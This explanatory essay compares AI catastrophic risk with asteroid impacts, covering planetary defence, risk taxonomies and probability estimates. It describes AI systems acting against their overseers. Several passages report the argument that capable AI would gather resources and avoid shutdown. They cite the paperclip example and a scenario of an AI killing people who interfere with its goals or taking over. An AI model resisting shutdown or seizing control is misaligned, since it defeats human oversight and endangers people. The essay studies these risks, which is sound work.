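# Consequences of framing AI risk alongside natural hazards like asteroids

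## What does it mean to list AI risk beside asteroids?

Governments, researchers and insurers keep lists of events that could severely harm a country or the whole world. Artificial intelligence (AI) now appears on many of these lists, sometimes within a line or two of asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an introductory textbook, names volcanic super-eruptions, climate change, viruses and AI in one sentence about threats to humanity. The grouping makes sense when the subject is how much harm they could do. But companies design and sell AI, unlike asteroids, and a reader who sees the two together may apply ideas about the causes and remedies of one to the other.

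A risk register is an official list of risks, usually scored by likelihood and impact. Researchers tend to concentrate on the most extreme risks. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that seriously harms or sets back civilisation worldwide. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. However, some laws reserve "existential" for extinction alone, and Beard and colleagues suggest that extinction risk might be better treated as a separate category. Mitigation means any measure that lowers the chance or severity of a harm, such as a flood wall or a law.

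### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster specialists see risk as depending on more than the dangerous thing itself. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), from the United Nations' disaster-reduction office, UNISDR, treats it as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is a process or event that can cause harm. Exposure is the people and property in its way, and vulnerability is whatever makes them easy to harm.

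In February 2013 an 18-metre asteroid exploded about 23 kilometres above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, blowing out windows and injuring more than 1,000 people, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The exploding rock was the hazard, the city beneath it was the exposure, and the city's window glass was much of the vulnerability. If the same rock had exploded over an empty stretch of the Pacific, the hazard would have been identical but there would have been almost no loss.

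Hazards in this scheme don't have to be natural, because the UN definition in PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* covers human activities as well as natural processes. A failing AI system therefore qualifies, and putting AI on a hazard list is not a category error under the standard vocabulary. Any objection has to be a narrower one about how the hazard relates to people's choices, which takes four more terms to describe.

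An exogenous risk is one whose chance of occurring does not depend on the choices of those exposed to it. A gardener can cover lettuces against hail, for example, but cannot make hail rarer. An endogenous risk is one that the exposed society's own choices produce or change, such as the risk of fire when a cook leaves a pan of hot oil unattended. A risk is adversarial if some agent, human or artificial, can choose its actions in response to defences, as a burglar does by trying the kitchen window when the front door has a better lock. A technology is dual-use if the same capability can bring benefit or harm. A ladder, for example, can be used to clear gutters or to break in through a bedroom window.

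AI can be endogenous, adversarial and dual-use at once. The distinction between exogenous and endogenous risks is also not sharp. In a chapter of Beard and colleagues' book on why societies collapse, Sabin Roman surveys models that start from an outside shock and models that start from internal problems such as inequality. Roman argues that even when the shock came from outside, the collapse can't be explained without the weaknesses that were already there. It is therefore safest to apply "exogenous" only to the hazard, because exposure and vulnerability nearly always result from what people do, such as building houses on the slopes of active volcanoes.

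### How planetary defence works

Planetary defence, the protection of Earth from asteroids and comets, is probably the clearest example of managing an exogenous hazard. It is a good reference case for that reason and because lists of risks place AI beside asteroids.

The work begins with surveys, in which telescopes photograph the sky repeatedly and astronomers look for points of light that have moved. An asteroid counts as near-Earth if its orbit comes within roughly 45 million kilometres of Earth's, according to the European Space Agency (ESA) article *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025). ESA's NEO Coordination Centre listed 43,214 of them on 30 November 2026. The catalogue is much more complete for large asteroids than for small ones. According to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), astronomers had found 874 asteroids wider than a kilometre, whose impact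 would have global effects, and expected only about 50 more. They had found 11,373 wider than 140 metres and expected another 14,000, so the search was about 45% complete. The US Congress had set NASA a target of 90% by 2020.

Software then fits an orbit to all the observations of an object and projects it at least a century ahead to see whether the object could hit Earth. Each new observation makes the orbit more certain. Analysts also check the residuals, the gaps between the object's observed and calculated positions, because a consistent gap suggests a faulty instrument or model. A newly found asteroid has a short record and a wide spread of possible paths, so its estimated chance of impact can rise for a while before it drops sharply, as happened with asteroid 2024 YR4 in early 2025.

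The agencies then publish the odds. ESA's public risk list includes every known asteroid with a non-zero chance of hitting Earth. At the end of November 2026 it had 2,219 entries, nearly all with odds far below 1%. *Newsletter July 2026* (2026), from ESA's NEO Coordination Centre, gives one recent entry, 2026 MT1, a total chance of about 1 in 120,000 of hitting Earth in 2052 or 2102. That put it in the top ten on a scale that combines the probability, energy and date of the possible impact.

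The response to rising odds is also settled in advance. Space agencies coordinate possible missions through the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group. Under SMPAG (2018), planning for a space mission should start when the probability of an impact within 50 years passes 1%, provided the object is large enough. Preparations on the ground should start when the probability of an impact within 20 years reaches 10%, for any object over 20 metres. They wait until 10% because by then astronomers can work out the "risk corridor", the strip of Earth's surface where the object might come down, and the towns along it can begin to plan. The 20-metre limit is low because the Chelyabinsk meteor surprised people.

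The last step is to deflect the asteroid or move people out of the way. Deflection relies on acting early enough for a very small change in speed to add up, over years, to a miss. NASA tested the idea on 26 September 2022, when its 580 kg spacecraft DART (the Double Asteroid Redirection Test) hit the asteroid Dimorphos at 6.1 kilometres per second. Dimorphos is 151 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos; neither threatened Earth. Each orbit used to take about 11 hours and 55 minutes, as Greenwood notes in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (2026). The collision shortened it by roughly 33 minutes, or between 4 and 5%, according to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026).

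That was more than the models had predicted. Rock and dust flying off the surface gave Dimorphos an extra push, and researchers do not yet know how much the size of such a push depends on an asteroid's interior. ESA's Hera spacecraft arrived in November 2026 to investigate. Its first images show a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos and hundreds of loose boulders moving around the pair. They also show that Dimorphos, which used to keep one face towards its parent asteroid, now tumbles. ESA plans to release two small satellites there in January 2027, partly to study the interior. DART proved that the method can work, but it is still unclear how well anyone could predict its effect on a different asteroid.

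No second DART is ready to launch, and The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that there was no way to deflect a dangerous asteroid. Detection is further along. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began its main survey around the start of July 2026 and could raise the known share of objects over 140 metres to around 70%, according to an estimate in Sky at Night Magazine's *11,000 new asteroids discovered by a brand new observatory*. The launch of NASA's dedicated space telescope, NEO Surveyor, has slipped from 2026 to 2028, while its estimated cost has risen from $1 billion to $1.6 billion; in October NASA (2026) was still working on the sunshade. China plans its own early-warning network, with spacecraft to watch for asteroids coming from the direction of the Sun, as Jones (2026) reported in *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids*. Katie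 Kumamoto, who heads the planetary defence group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026) that one of the biggest risks is not knowing where all the objects are.

The whole sequence relies on facts about asteroids so obvious that they are easy to overlook. Measuring an asteroid's orbit does not change it. An asteroid cannot change course in response to an approaching deflection mission. And no industry depends on letting asteroids hit Earth.

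Human choices affect how well people can defend against asteroids. The NASA Office of Inspector General found in 2025 that a single full-time civil servant, with help from one contractor, was overseeing NASA's planetary defence office. The word "exogenous" doesn't fit asteroid risk perfectly, since the chance of an impact depends on people's choices once they can deflect an asteroid. But the supply of asteroids on dangerous orbits is still exogenous, because no human policy adds to it.

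### What "AI risk" refers to

It is harder to say what the survey would look for with AI, because people who worry about an AI catastrophe have at least three different things in mind.

AI risk includes misuse, in which people use AI to do harm, for instance to run cyberattacks, guide armed drones, or automate scams that trick employees into handing over passwords. It also includes loss of control, in which an AI system pursues a goal its makers did not intend and nobody can stop or correct it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the usual argument for this second risk, which is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and almost any final goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. A very capable system with a harmless-sounding goal could therefore do enormous damage while pursuing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's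 example is a machine that makes paperclips and treats people as an obstacle or as raw material.

The remaining possibility is gradual accumulation, which Kasirzadeh wants readers to take more seriously. In her account, smaller harms from AI, such as disinformation, surveillance, lost jobs and insecure systems, build up and reinforce one another. They weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust until a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. She calls this "accumulative" risk and contrasts it with "decisive" risk, the sudden takeover. Her argument relies on systems analysis, and no past example exists to test it against, though the same is true of the takeover. The categories also overlap, since Kasirzadeh counts malicious use among the harms that can accumulate, and a large enough cyberattack could be a disaster on its own.

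"Asteroid impact" names one hazard, while "AI risk" names a family of hazards with different causes. Asteroid impacts differ enormously in size, but the physical process is the same each time, and the same few measures (finding the asteroid, tracking it, deflecting it and evacuating the area) apply with adjustments to nearly all of them. A measure that helps against one AI hazard may do little about another. Restricting who can use a powerful model is a sensible response to misuse, but it does not obviously help if the problem is how the model itself behaves when its developer uses it, and it is even less relevant to the slow decline of public trust. A trigger like "1% within 50 years" has a definite meaning for an asteroid, but is harder to interpret for an accumulative catastrophe, which may not happen on any particular day.

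Many other entries on these lists also group different risks together. "Pandemic" covers both viruses that jump from animals and viruses that people engineer. An asteroid impact is unusually simple, and listing it beside the other entries may make them all look simpler than they are. Of the three kinds of AI catastrophe, a sudden takeover looks most like an impact because it is one event with one date. It therefore fits a list of events much more obviously than slow erosion does.

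The word "risk" is also ambiguous. Kasirzadeh separates four uses of it: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its expected cost, which is probability times consequence. In her example, a 1% chance of wrong medical advice from a chatbot, at an average liability claim of $500,000, comes to an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. With an asteroid, it hardly matters which use is meant, because the event and its cause are so closely tied and the odds are on a public web page. "AI" on a list could name an event, but it reads more like a cause, and readers can't tell from a score beside it which event was scored.

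### Right about severity, wrong about remedies

A list of causes of death might rank heart disease, road accidents and murder accurately without indicating that only murder calls for detectives. The list misleads nobody, because everybody already knows how murder differs from heart disease. The worry about listing AI beside asteroids is that readers may not know how these risks differ, so a list that is accurate about severity could still mislead them about causes and remedies.

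Listing AI risk beside asteroids need not blur the difference between them, and can sharpen it. People who write about global catastrophes are often the ones who insist most on that difference. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines natural existential risks as those that don't originate in human activity, and its entry adds that human-made ones are generally thought more serious. Martin Rees writes in the preface to Beard and colleagues' book that the worst threats are no longer natural. A 2025 essay in UnHerd argues that the asteroid threat is static and easy to picture while AI is neither, and that human-made dangers call for work on their root causes.

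Common lists are also useful in practice, even when the hazards have different causes. All-hazards planning means preparing for consequences that many hazards share. A hospital's backup generator, for example, is as useful after an AI-assisted attack on the power grid as after a storm.

People who use such lists may choose different, and worse, measures for AI than they would have chosen had they considered it by itself. The concern is that they will focus too much on monitoring and preparation, as they would for hazards that people don't cause, and too little on what developers build and release. This causal effect is hard to establish. A government that monitors AI and leaves its developers alone may have picked up the habit from its risk register, or it may have carefully considered how AI differs from natural hazards and decided that it wants the industry.

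## How do researchers' lists of global catastrophes classify AI?

Scholars were listing AI beside asteroids before any AI system could have hurt many people. An early and influential example is Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the UN's disaster-reduction office, credit him with proposing the study of such risks as a single academic field.

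Bostrom sorts catastrophes by outcome rather than cause. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop into anything more advanced. In a "shriek", a far more advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a small part of what would have been worth having. In a "whimper", such a civilisation arises but slowly loses almost everything of value.

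Bostrom classifies both asteroid impacts and AI as bangs. His 2002 list gives eleven bangs in rough order of likelihood, with "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth and an asteroid or comet impact tenth. His AI example works much like the paperclip machine, except that it turns the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem. The definition fits AI better than it fits the asteroid, because a bang has to result from an accident or a deliberate act of destruction, and an asteroid impact is an accident only in a loose sense. AI also appears among the shrieks, both as a superintelligence that imposes its faulty goals and as the instrument of a small group that chooses the goals for everyone else. Asteroid impacts appear only once on the list.

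Later authors mostly went back to sorting catastrophes by origin. The main works are *Our Final Century* (2003) by the astronomer Martin Rees; *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) by the American judge Richard Posner; *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković; *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* (2015) by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, for the Global Challenges Foundation; and *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord.

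| List | Sorts by | Asteroid impact | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | How the catastrophe ends | Bang | Bang or shriek |
| Rees, 2003 | Source of the threat, chapter by chapter | Baseline natural hazard | Future technology |
| Posner, 2004 | Nature, accident or intent | Natural catastrophe | Scientific accident |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | Nature, unintended consequences or hostile acts | Risk from nature | Unintended consequence |
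| Global Challenges Foundation, 2015 | Origin and date together | "Exogenic" risk | Emerging risk |
| Ord, 2020 | Origin and date together | Natural risk | Future risk |

Posner's scheme ties a catastrophe's class most directly to its remedy. Technology may help prevent asteroid impacts, but it causes scientific accidents, and Posner thought slowing it down might be the right response to those.

The other headings are less useful. "Emerging" and "future" only describe when a risk arises, and AI no longer fits either. "Scientific accident" and "unintended consequence" describe mistakes by a system's builders, which leaves no obvious place for the use of AI as a weapon. The 2008 collection has a part on hostile acts, but its chapters cover nuclear weapons, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarian government. No heading in the table indicates that the source of the danger might also be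 valuable.

Some of these authors also ranked risks by size, which again ignores differences in origin. *A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015) describes the grid that Bostrom and Ćirković used, on which a risk is existential if it is "transgenerational" in scope and "terminal" in intensity. A large enough asteroid and a badly enough designed superintelligence would fall in the same cell. Ord also estimates the probability of each risk, and his estimate for AI is the highest.

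The scholarly lists mostly separate AI from natural hazards by origin, though. Sundaram and Mani report a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that classifies asteroids, volcanoes and space weather as exogenous, and AI, climate change, nuclear war and biological agents as endogenous. He considers the exogenous group unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. He is less certain about the endogenous group, so he thinks it deserves more work on prevention.

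### Sorting by what breaks

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh point out in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* that the best way to categorise risks depends partly on what the categories are for. A government stockpiling food needs to know what could ruin the harvest, but it has much less need to know whether the cause is natural, such as a volcanic eruption, or human, such as a war.

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) classifies risks by which critical system would fail, how the failure would spread around the world, and why people would not prevent or contain it. A critical system is one whose disturbance could sharply reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form, such as the climate or the electricity supply. In a large asteroid impact, the food system would fail because dust blocked the sunlight. The atmosphere would spread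 the dust, and people would not have prevented the impact because nobody had the technology to deflect the asteroid.

Super-eruptions and nuclear wars would also darken the sky, so this scheme groups them with asteroid impacts, whether the cause is natural or human. The cause should not matter here, because producing food without sunlight would help against all three.

The scheme includes "weaponised artificial intelligence" as one of its eight example scenarios. Avin and colleagues describe how a cyberattack could shut down health systems, mines and power plants at the speed of digital communication, and reach further if it copied itself. An AI attack would presumably spread in much the same way. The scheme therefore places AI far from asteroids, but only because the damage travels through cables instead of air. A solar storm that knocked out power grids might well be closer to AI on this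 scheme than to an asteroid, even though solar storms, unlike AI, are natural.

Classifying risks by how prevention fails would show the differences between AI and asteroids more clearly. One failure that Avin and colleagues discuss is the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, where the authorities supervising the Japanese nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. An AI regulator could end up with the same conflict of interest, which space agencies don't face with asteroids. Avin and colleagues leave failed prevention out of their tables because it splits every scenario into many smaller ones. For example, a pandemic that starts because nobody paid for veterinary surveillance is a different policy problem from one that starts with a laboratory leak. That is a fair reason, but it means the two tables cover what AI might damage and not why people might fail to prevent it.

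*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas 2024, first released in 2018) uses the disaster specialists' three components to write existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. The formula is more a reminder that reducing any factor reduces the risk than a way to calculate it. Liu, Lauta and Maas think researchers have concentrated too much on the hazard. They also sort vulnerabilities and exposures by how they arise: from human nature or humanity's place in the universe, from neglect, from misguided action, or on purpose.

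An asteroid threatens people simply because they all live on Earth, whereas much of their exposure to AI comes from what they install. For example, a hospital buys the software, or a ministry connects it to its records. A plain list of hazards would miss this difference, although the difference concerns how people become exposed to harm and not where the harm comes from.

Liu and colleagues also show how one AI system can lower one risk while raising others. AI surveillance might catch somebody engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a totalitarian government identify targets, or reveal where a rival keeps its nuclear weapons, making deterrence less stable. They worry that a neat technical fix, such as funding research on AI safety, could give politicians an excuse to avoid harder changes. They base this concern on politicians' incentives and don't give an example of it happening.

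### Sorting by layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), sort every risk three times, once for each stage at which people might stop it. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from going global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability that a risk causes extinction is then

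p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention, g the chance that it goes on to get past response, and e the chance that it finally gets past resilience. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 0.2, g is 0.5 and e is 0.1. Then p is 1%. Lowering c by 0.1 cuts p to 0.5%, while lowering g by the same 0.1 only cuts it to 0.8%. Halving any one of the three always halves p, so the authors recommend asking which of them it is possible to halve most often.

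The researchers classify an asteroid strike as natural in origin, large in scale and a threat to humanity's habitat. "Large" means that the damage is global before anyone can respond, so the probability of it becoming global (g) is close to 1 and very hard to reduce. Money does more good in the other two layers, where it can pay for finding and deflecting asteroids and for securing the food supply.

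Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of an AI system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. They classify this catastrophe's origin as "unseen", because the few people who set it off don't know about the danger. It grows by "leverage", in one or a few big jumps, and reaches everyone through "agency", meaning that something deliberately tries to reach them all. The agency label matters most for a comparison with asteroids. The researchers note that an agent can anticipate survivors' plans and act against them, which a cloud of dust cannot do.

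The "unseen" label no longer fits well. The paper used it because its authors knew of no machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. But Bostrom had described the outcome eighteen years earlier, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton later left Google to talk about such risks openly, as Kasirzadeh notes. In the paper's terms, a harm that a small group can foresee but doesn't intend is an "accident". The label affects which measures the paper suggests. Those for unseen risks include regular scanning for new dangers, while those for accidents include fail-safe design, insurance and, in some cases, abandoning the technology for a safer one. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, the paper's label would be "malicious".

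The table has no column for usefulness, though the paper's reasoning suggests one could be relevant. The paper begins by observing that people tend to scale up what helps them and avoid what harms them, which acts as a kind of automatic prevention. With AI, this tendency could instead increase the danger, because people scale it up for its benefits and the danger grows with it.

### Sudden and gradual AI catastrophes

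In most of these schemes, the AI disaster happens quickly. Kasirzadeh links this to how researchers define a catastrophe. She quotes Ord, who takes the word to mean "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. A list based on that definition leaves out what she calls accumulative risk, however likely it is.

An accumulative catastrophe, unlike a decisive takeover, develops in stages. Small disturbances spread through connected systems, feedback amplifies them, and at some threshold the whole arrangement changes abruptly. Her thought experiment, set in 2040, combines three problems that would not individually destroy civilisation: hijacked household devices attack power grids, AI-made propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

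Bostrom's categories could have included this, since a collapse without recovery counts as a crunch. But he listed no AI scenario among his crunches, and he thought crunches much less likely than bangs.

Asteroid catastrophes may also be a little less sudden than they look. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite research suggesting that ecosystems had already lost resilience before an impact or a wave of eruptions caused a mass extinction. But the asteroid played no part in that earlier weakening, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario AI causes the weakening and the final trigger could be almost anything.

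Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, drops the single AI entry and describes six separate risks along seven dimensions. These are whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI succeeds at something bad or fails at something good, whether a human or an AI acts, whether one agent is involved or many, whether the causal path is linear, whether the harm spills over onto outsiders, and whether it is a direct or a knock-on effect. Each answer points to measures that suit it. Four of the dimensions are enough to show how differently three of the risks come out:

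| | Chemical, biological or nuclear misuse | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional | Variable | Unintentional |
| Who acts | Humans | AI | Variable |
| Agents | One | One | Many |
| Causal path | Linear | Linear | Non-linear |
| Examples of matching measures | Customer checks, model security | Capability tests, visibility into what AI agents do | Incident analysis, maps of how agents interact |

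Most of this form would be blank for an asteroid, which has no intentions and cannot succeed or fail. The causal path is the part that applies to both asteroids and AI. Sudden loss of control is linear, and Chin recommends traditional risk management for linear risks, so lessons from planetary defence probably transfer best to it. They transfer worst to gradual loss of control, where the hazard is AI that is good at many things, which Chin calls largely desirable. This makes the hazard difficult to stop at the source, so much of the work has to happen later, in how society adopts the technology and supports people who lose their jobs.

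Chin concedes that the choice of dimensions is subjective. The paper's text and summary table classify gradual loss of control differently on two of the seven dimensions. Chin also matches measures to attributes using judgement and earlier literature, not trials. Even so, a reader learns far more about what to do from "intentional, human, linear" than from the label "emerging".

### Baum's case against the natural/human division

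The division between natural and human-made catastrophes supports a well-known argument that natural ones must be a small threat to humanity's survival. Baum (2022) explains and then criticizes this argument in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*. For an event that has never happened, one standard estimate of its yearly probability is P = 1/(3n), where n is the number of years without it. Humans have lasted about 200,000 years, so the formula puts the probability of natural extinction at roughly 2 in a million per year. Nuclear weapons were only 77 years old when Baum wrote, so the same formula gives about 4 in 1,000 for them. The difference is due to the short nuclear record at least as much as to the danger of the weapons.

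Baum objects that the formula assumes a constant risk, although the people at risk have changed enormously. For nearly all of human history, an ordinary solar storm did no harm. In 1859 a large one disrupted telegraph systems, and today a similar storm could damage power networks and satellites. Small asteroids used to explode in the air without consequence. Between 1990 and 2018, by Baum's count, seven such explosions prompted some kind of military reaction, and he fears that a nuclear power could one day mistake one for an attack. The survival of scattered hunter-gatherers is poor evidence about either danger, and even poorer evidence about the collapse of civilisation, which has existed for only about 10,000 years.

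He finds only one natural catastrophe in which human activity makes no difference, the explosion of a nearby star. He therefore suggests, fairly tentatively, that researchers might abandon the division. He also argues that sturdier infrastructure and local self-sufficiency help whatever the cause, which is the same practical reason that supports all-hazards planning.

His argument is persuasive about vulnerability and exposure, which nearly all of his examples concern. But he writes that natural hazards themselves have probably stayed about constant over human history, since it would be an odd coincidence if they had intensified just as civilisation emerged. His argument depends on this, because if asteroids had also become more frequent, he could not attribute the change in risk to human society. Society affects how exposed people are to asteroids, but not how often they arrive. With AI,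 the hazard itself is new, and it grows as companies build more capable systems.

Baum notes that people could create an asteroid hazard by using deflection technology to steer a harmless object towards Earth. He thinks this is unlikely, because anyone who wanted to do that much damage would have easier ways to do it. Pandemics are a stronger challenge to the division between natural and human-caused hazards. A virus that jumps from a wild animal is natural by most definitions, but the jump is more likely when people crowd into the animal's habitat or keep livestock in factory farms. Whether a hazard arises can therefore depend on people to varying degrees, with asteroids near one end, AI at the other and pandemics in between.

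The distinction between natural and human-made catastrophes matters little when a government plans food reserves and backup power. It matters more for prevention, because a law can reduce the number of dangerous AI systems that companies build but not the number of asteroids.

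## Can the chance of an AI catastrophe be estimated like that of an asteroid strike?

Anyone dividing a budget between preventing asteroid strikes and preventing AI catastrophes would like to know how likely each is. Astronomers can estimate roughly how often asteroids of a given size hit Earth, and can usually tell whether a particular asteroid will. People also publish odds for AI catastrophes, sometimes in the same table as the asteroid odds, but they estimate them very differently.

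### Return periods from craters and telescopes

A return period is the average time between events of at least a given size. Researchers estimate it for asteroid strikes partly from craters on the Moon, which last much longer than those on Earth. They date an area of the lunar surface from its rocks, count the craters above a certain size, and estimate how big an asteroid must be to make a crater of that size. In *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the near-Earth asteroid population, an asteroid one kilometre wide leaves a lunar crater about 20 kilometres across. Small craters are poorer evidence because falling debris from larger impacts can also make them.

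Sky surveys provide a largely separate estimate. Astronomers count the asteroids they have found, correct for those they have probably missed, and multiply the total by the average chance that one such asteroid hits Earth. *NEOMOD 3* estimates that there are about 20,000 near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres, and that each has, on average, a little over 2 chances in 1,000 of hitting Earth in a million years. Together, these figures imply 40 to 50 impacts per million years, or about one every 20,000 years. Asteroids wider than a kilometre hit about once every 640,000 years. The cratering rate that the model implies for the Moon falls roughly between two older estimates from crater counts, which is reasonable support for both methods.

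Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, estimated the chance more directly by simulating 5 million asteroids for 150 years, three of which hit Earth. Scaled to the real population of asteroids over 140 metres, this gives an impact chance of about 1 in 11,000 per year. With only three hits, one more or one fewer would have changed the answer by a third. Still, the result is within a factor of two or so of the survey estimate. It is also fairly reassuring that an estimate from 1958 (about 1 in 22,000 per year) is close to one from 2024 (1 in 25,000), although astronomers discovered nearly all the known objects in between.

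The estimates agree much less closely for small asteroids. In *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, Cheng and Scolnic (2026) converted twelve records of impacts on Earth, the Moon, Mars and Jupiter into rates for objects wider than 10 metres. The records for Earth imply 2 to 21 times as many impacts as the models predict, and the lunar records disagree with one another by a factor of about 100. Comets may explain part of the gap for Earth, but the question is still open.

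A return period is also only a long-run average, and astronomers can improve on it by searching for asteroids. One impact per 640,000 years is about 1 in 6,400 per century. But astronomers have already found about 95% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of these has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth soon. The remaining risk comes from the undiscovered 5%, which reduces the odds to about 1 in 128,000. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a very similar figure from Ord's *The Precipice*, 1 in 120,000 for this century. Both figures are for any impact of this size, and the chance of one that kills everybody is much lower.

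### What happened with 2024 YR4

The average hardly matters for a single asteroid once astronomers have measured its orbit well enough. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Within a week they had identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032, according to *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on possible earlier sightings of the asteroid. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a collaboration of observatories and modellers, issues a warning when an object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. 2024 YR4 soon passed that threshold. The table gives the odds from IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) and, for 19 and 20 February, from BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero*.

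| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

The peak of 3.1% was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. European astronomers' separate estimate peaked at 2.8%, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*.

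An example with invented numbers shows why the chance of an impact can rise before it drops. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross Earth's path somewhere along a line a million kilometres long. Earth is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so it takes up 1.3% of the line, and the chance of an impact is about 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If later observations shorten the line again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost zero.

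By then the remaining question was whether 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon, and the estimated chance had settled at about 4%. The asteroid was fading from view, and most people expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. But astronomers found two brief opportunities to photograph it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) used those images to reduce the uncertainty in its position by a factor of 32. They now expect it to pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800, and rule out any impact with Earth for the next 100 years.

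Astronomers have also issued enough asteroid warnings to have a track record. Another asteroid, 2025 FA22, was initially given a 1 in 8,300 chance of hitting Earth, but observers later ruled out an impact. *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements* (2010) relates the chance that a warning ends in an impact to how often asteroids of that size hit Earth and how often monitoring systems find apparent threats. If, say, asteroids of some size hit once in 1,000 years and astronomers announced ten such threats a year, only about one announcement in 10,000 could end in an impact.

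### What 200,000 years of survival can prove

Asteroids are only one natural danger, and nobody can be sure of having listed them all. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, get round this by asking how high the total risk could be, given how long people have already survived. Assume that natural extinction has a constant rate, m per year. The chance of surviving T years is then

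exp(−mT)

Fossils show that modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a constant extinction rate of m per year, the chance of surviving that long is exp(−200,000m). This chance is one in a million when 200,000m = 13.8, so m is about 0.000069, or 1 in 14,000 per year. At any higher rate, humanity's survival would have been even less likely.

Rejecting an extinction rate only if it gives humanity less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long is a very strict standard. With a threshold of one in ten, the upper limit becomes 1 in 87,000 per year. Counting from 2 million years ago, when the first members of the genus *Homo* appeared, lowers it to 1 in 870,000. These are all upper limits, and the true rate could be far below them.

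One objection is that humans can do this calculation only because they survived. Perhaps extinction was always likely and they were very lucky. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test it by supposing that early humans had to pass a further step, such as inventing language or writing, before they could study their own past.

In a model where that step could happen by chance at any time, the effect raises the strictest bound by only about a fifth, even if the step would normally take billions of years. Under a high extinction rate, most groups that ever did science would have started early, because slower ones would usually have gone extinct first. They would therefore look back on a shorter history than humans do.

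The bound fails if the step always takes nearly 200,000 years. Every group of scientists would then have a long history behind it, however dangerous its world, so the length of that history would not show how dangerous the world is. The paper rejects this possibility mainly because such exact timing is implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the timing was flexible.

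None of this helps estimate the risk from AI. Like the formula that Baum criticizes, the method assumes that the risk has not grown, and for nearly all of those 200,000 years there was no AI to survive. Counting only the years since a technology appeared leaves too short a record. Surviving ten years of a new technology rules out only yearly extinction chances above about one in five, if we reject any rate that would have given us less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving. Even that assumes the technology stayed equally dangerous for the whole decade, which is a poor assumption about AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do think that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but they admit that this conclusion relies far more on speculation.

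### Published odds for AI

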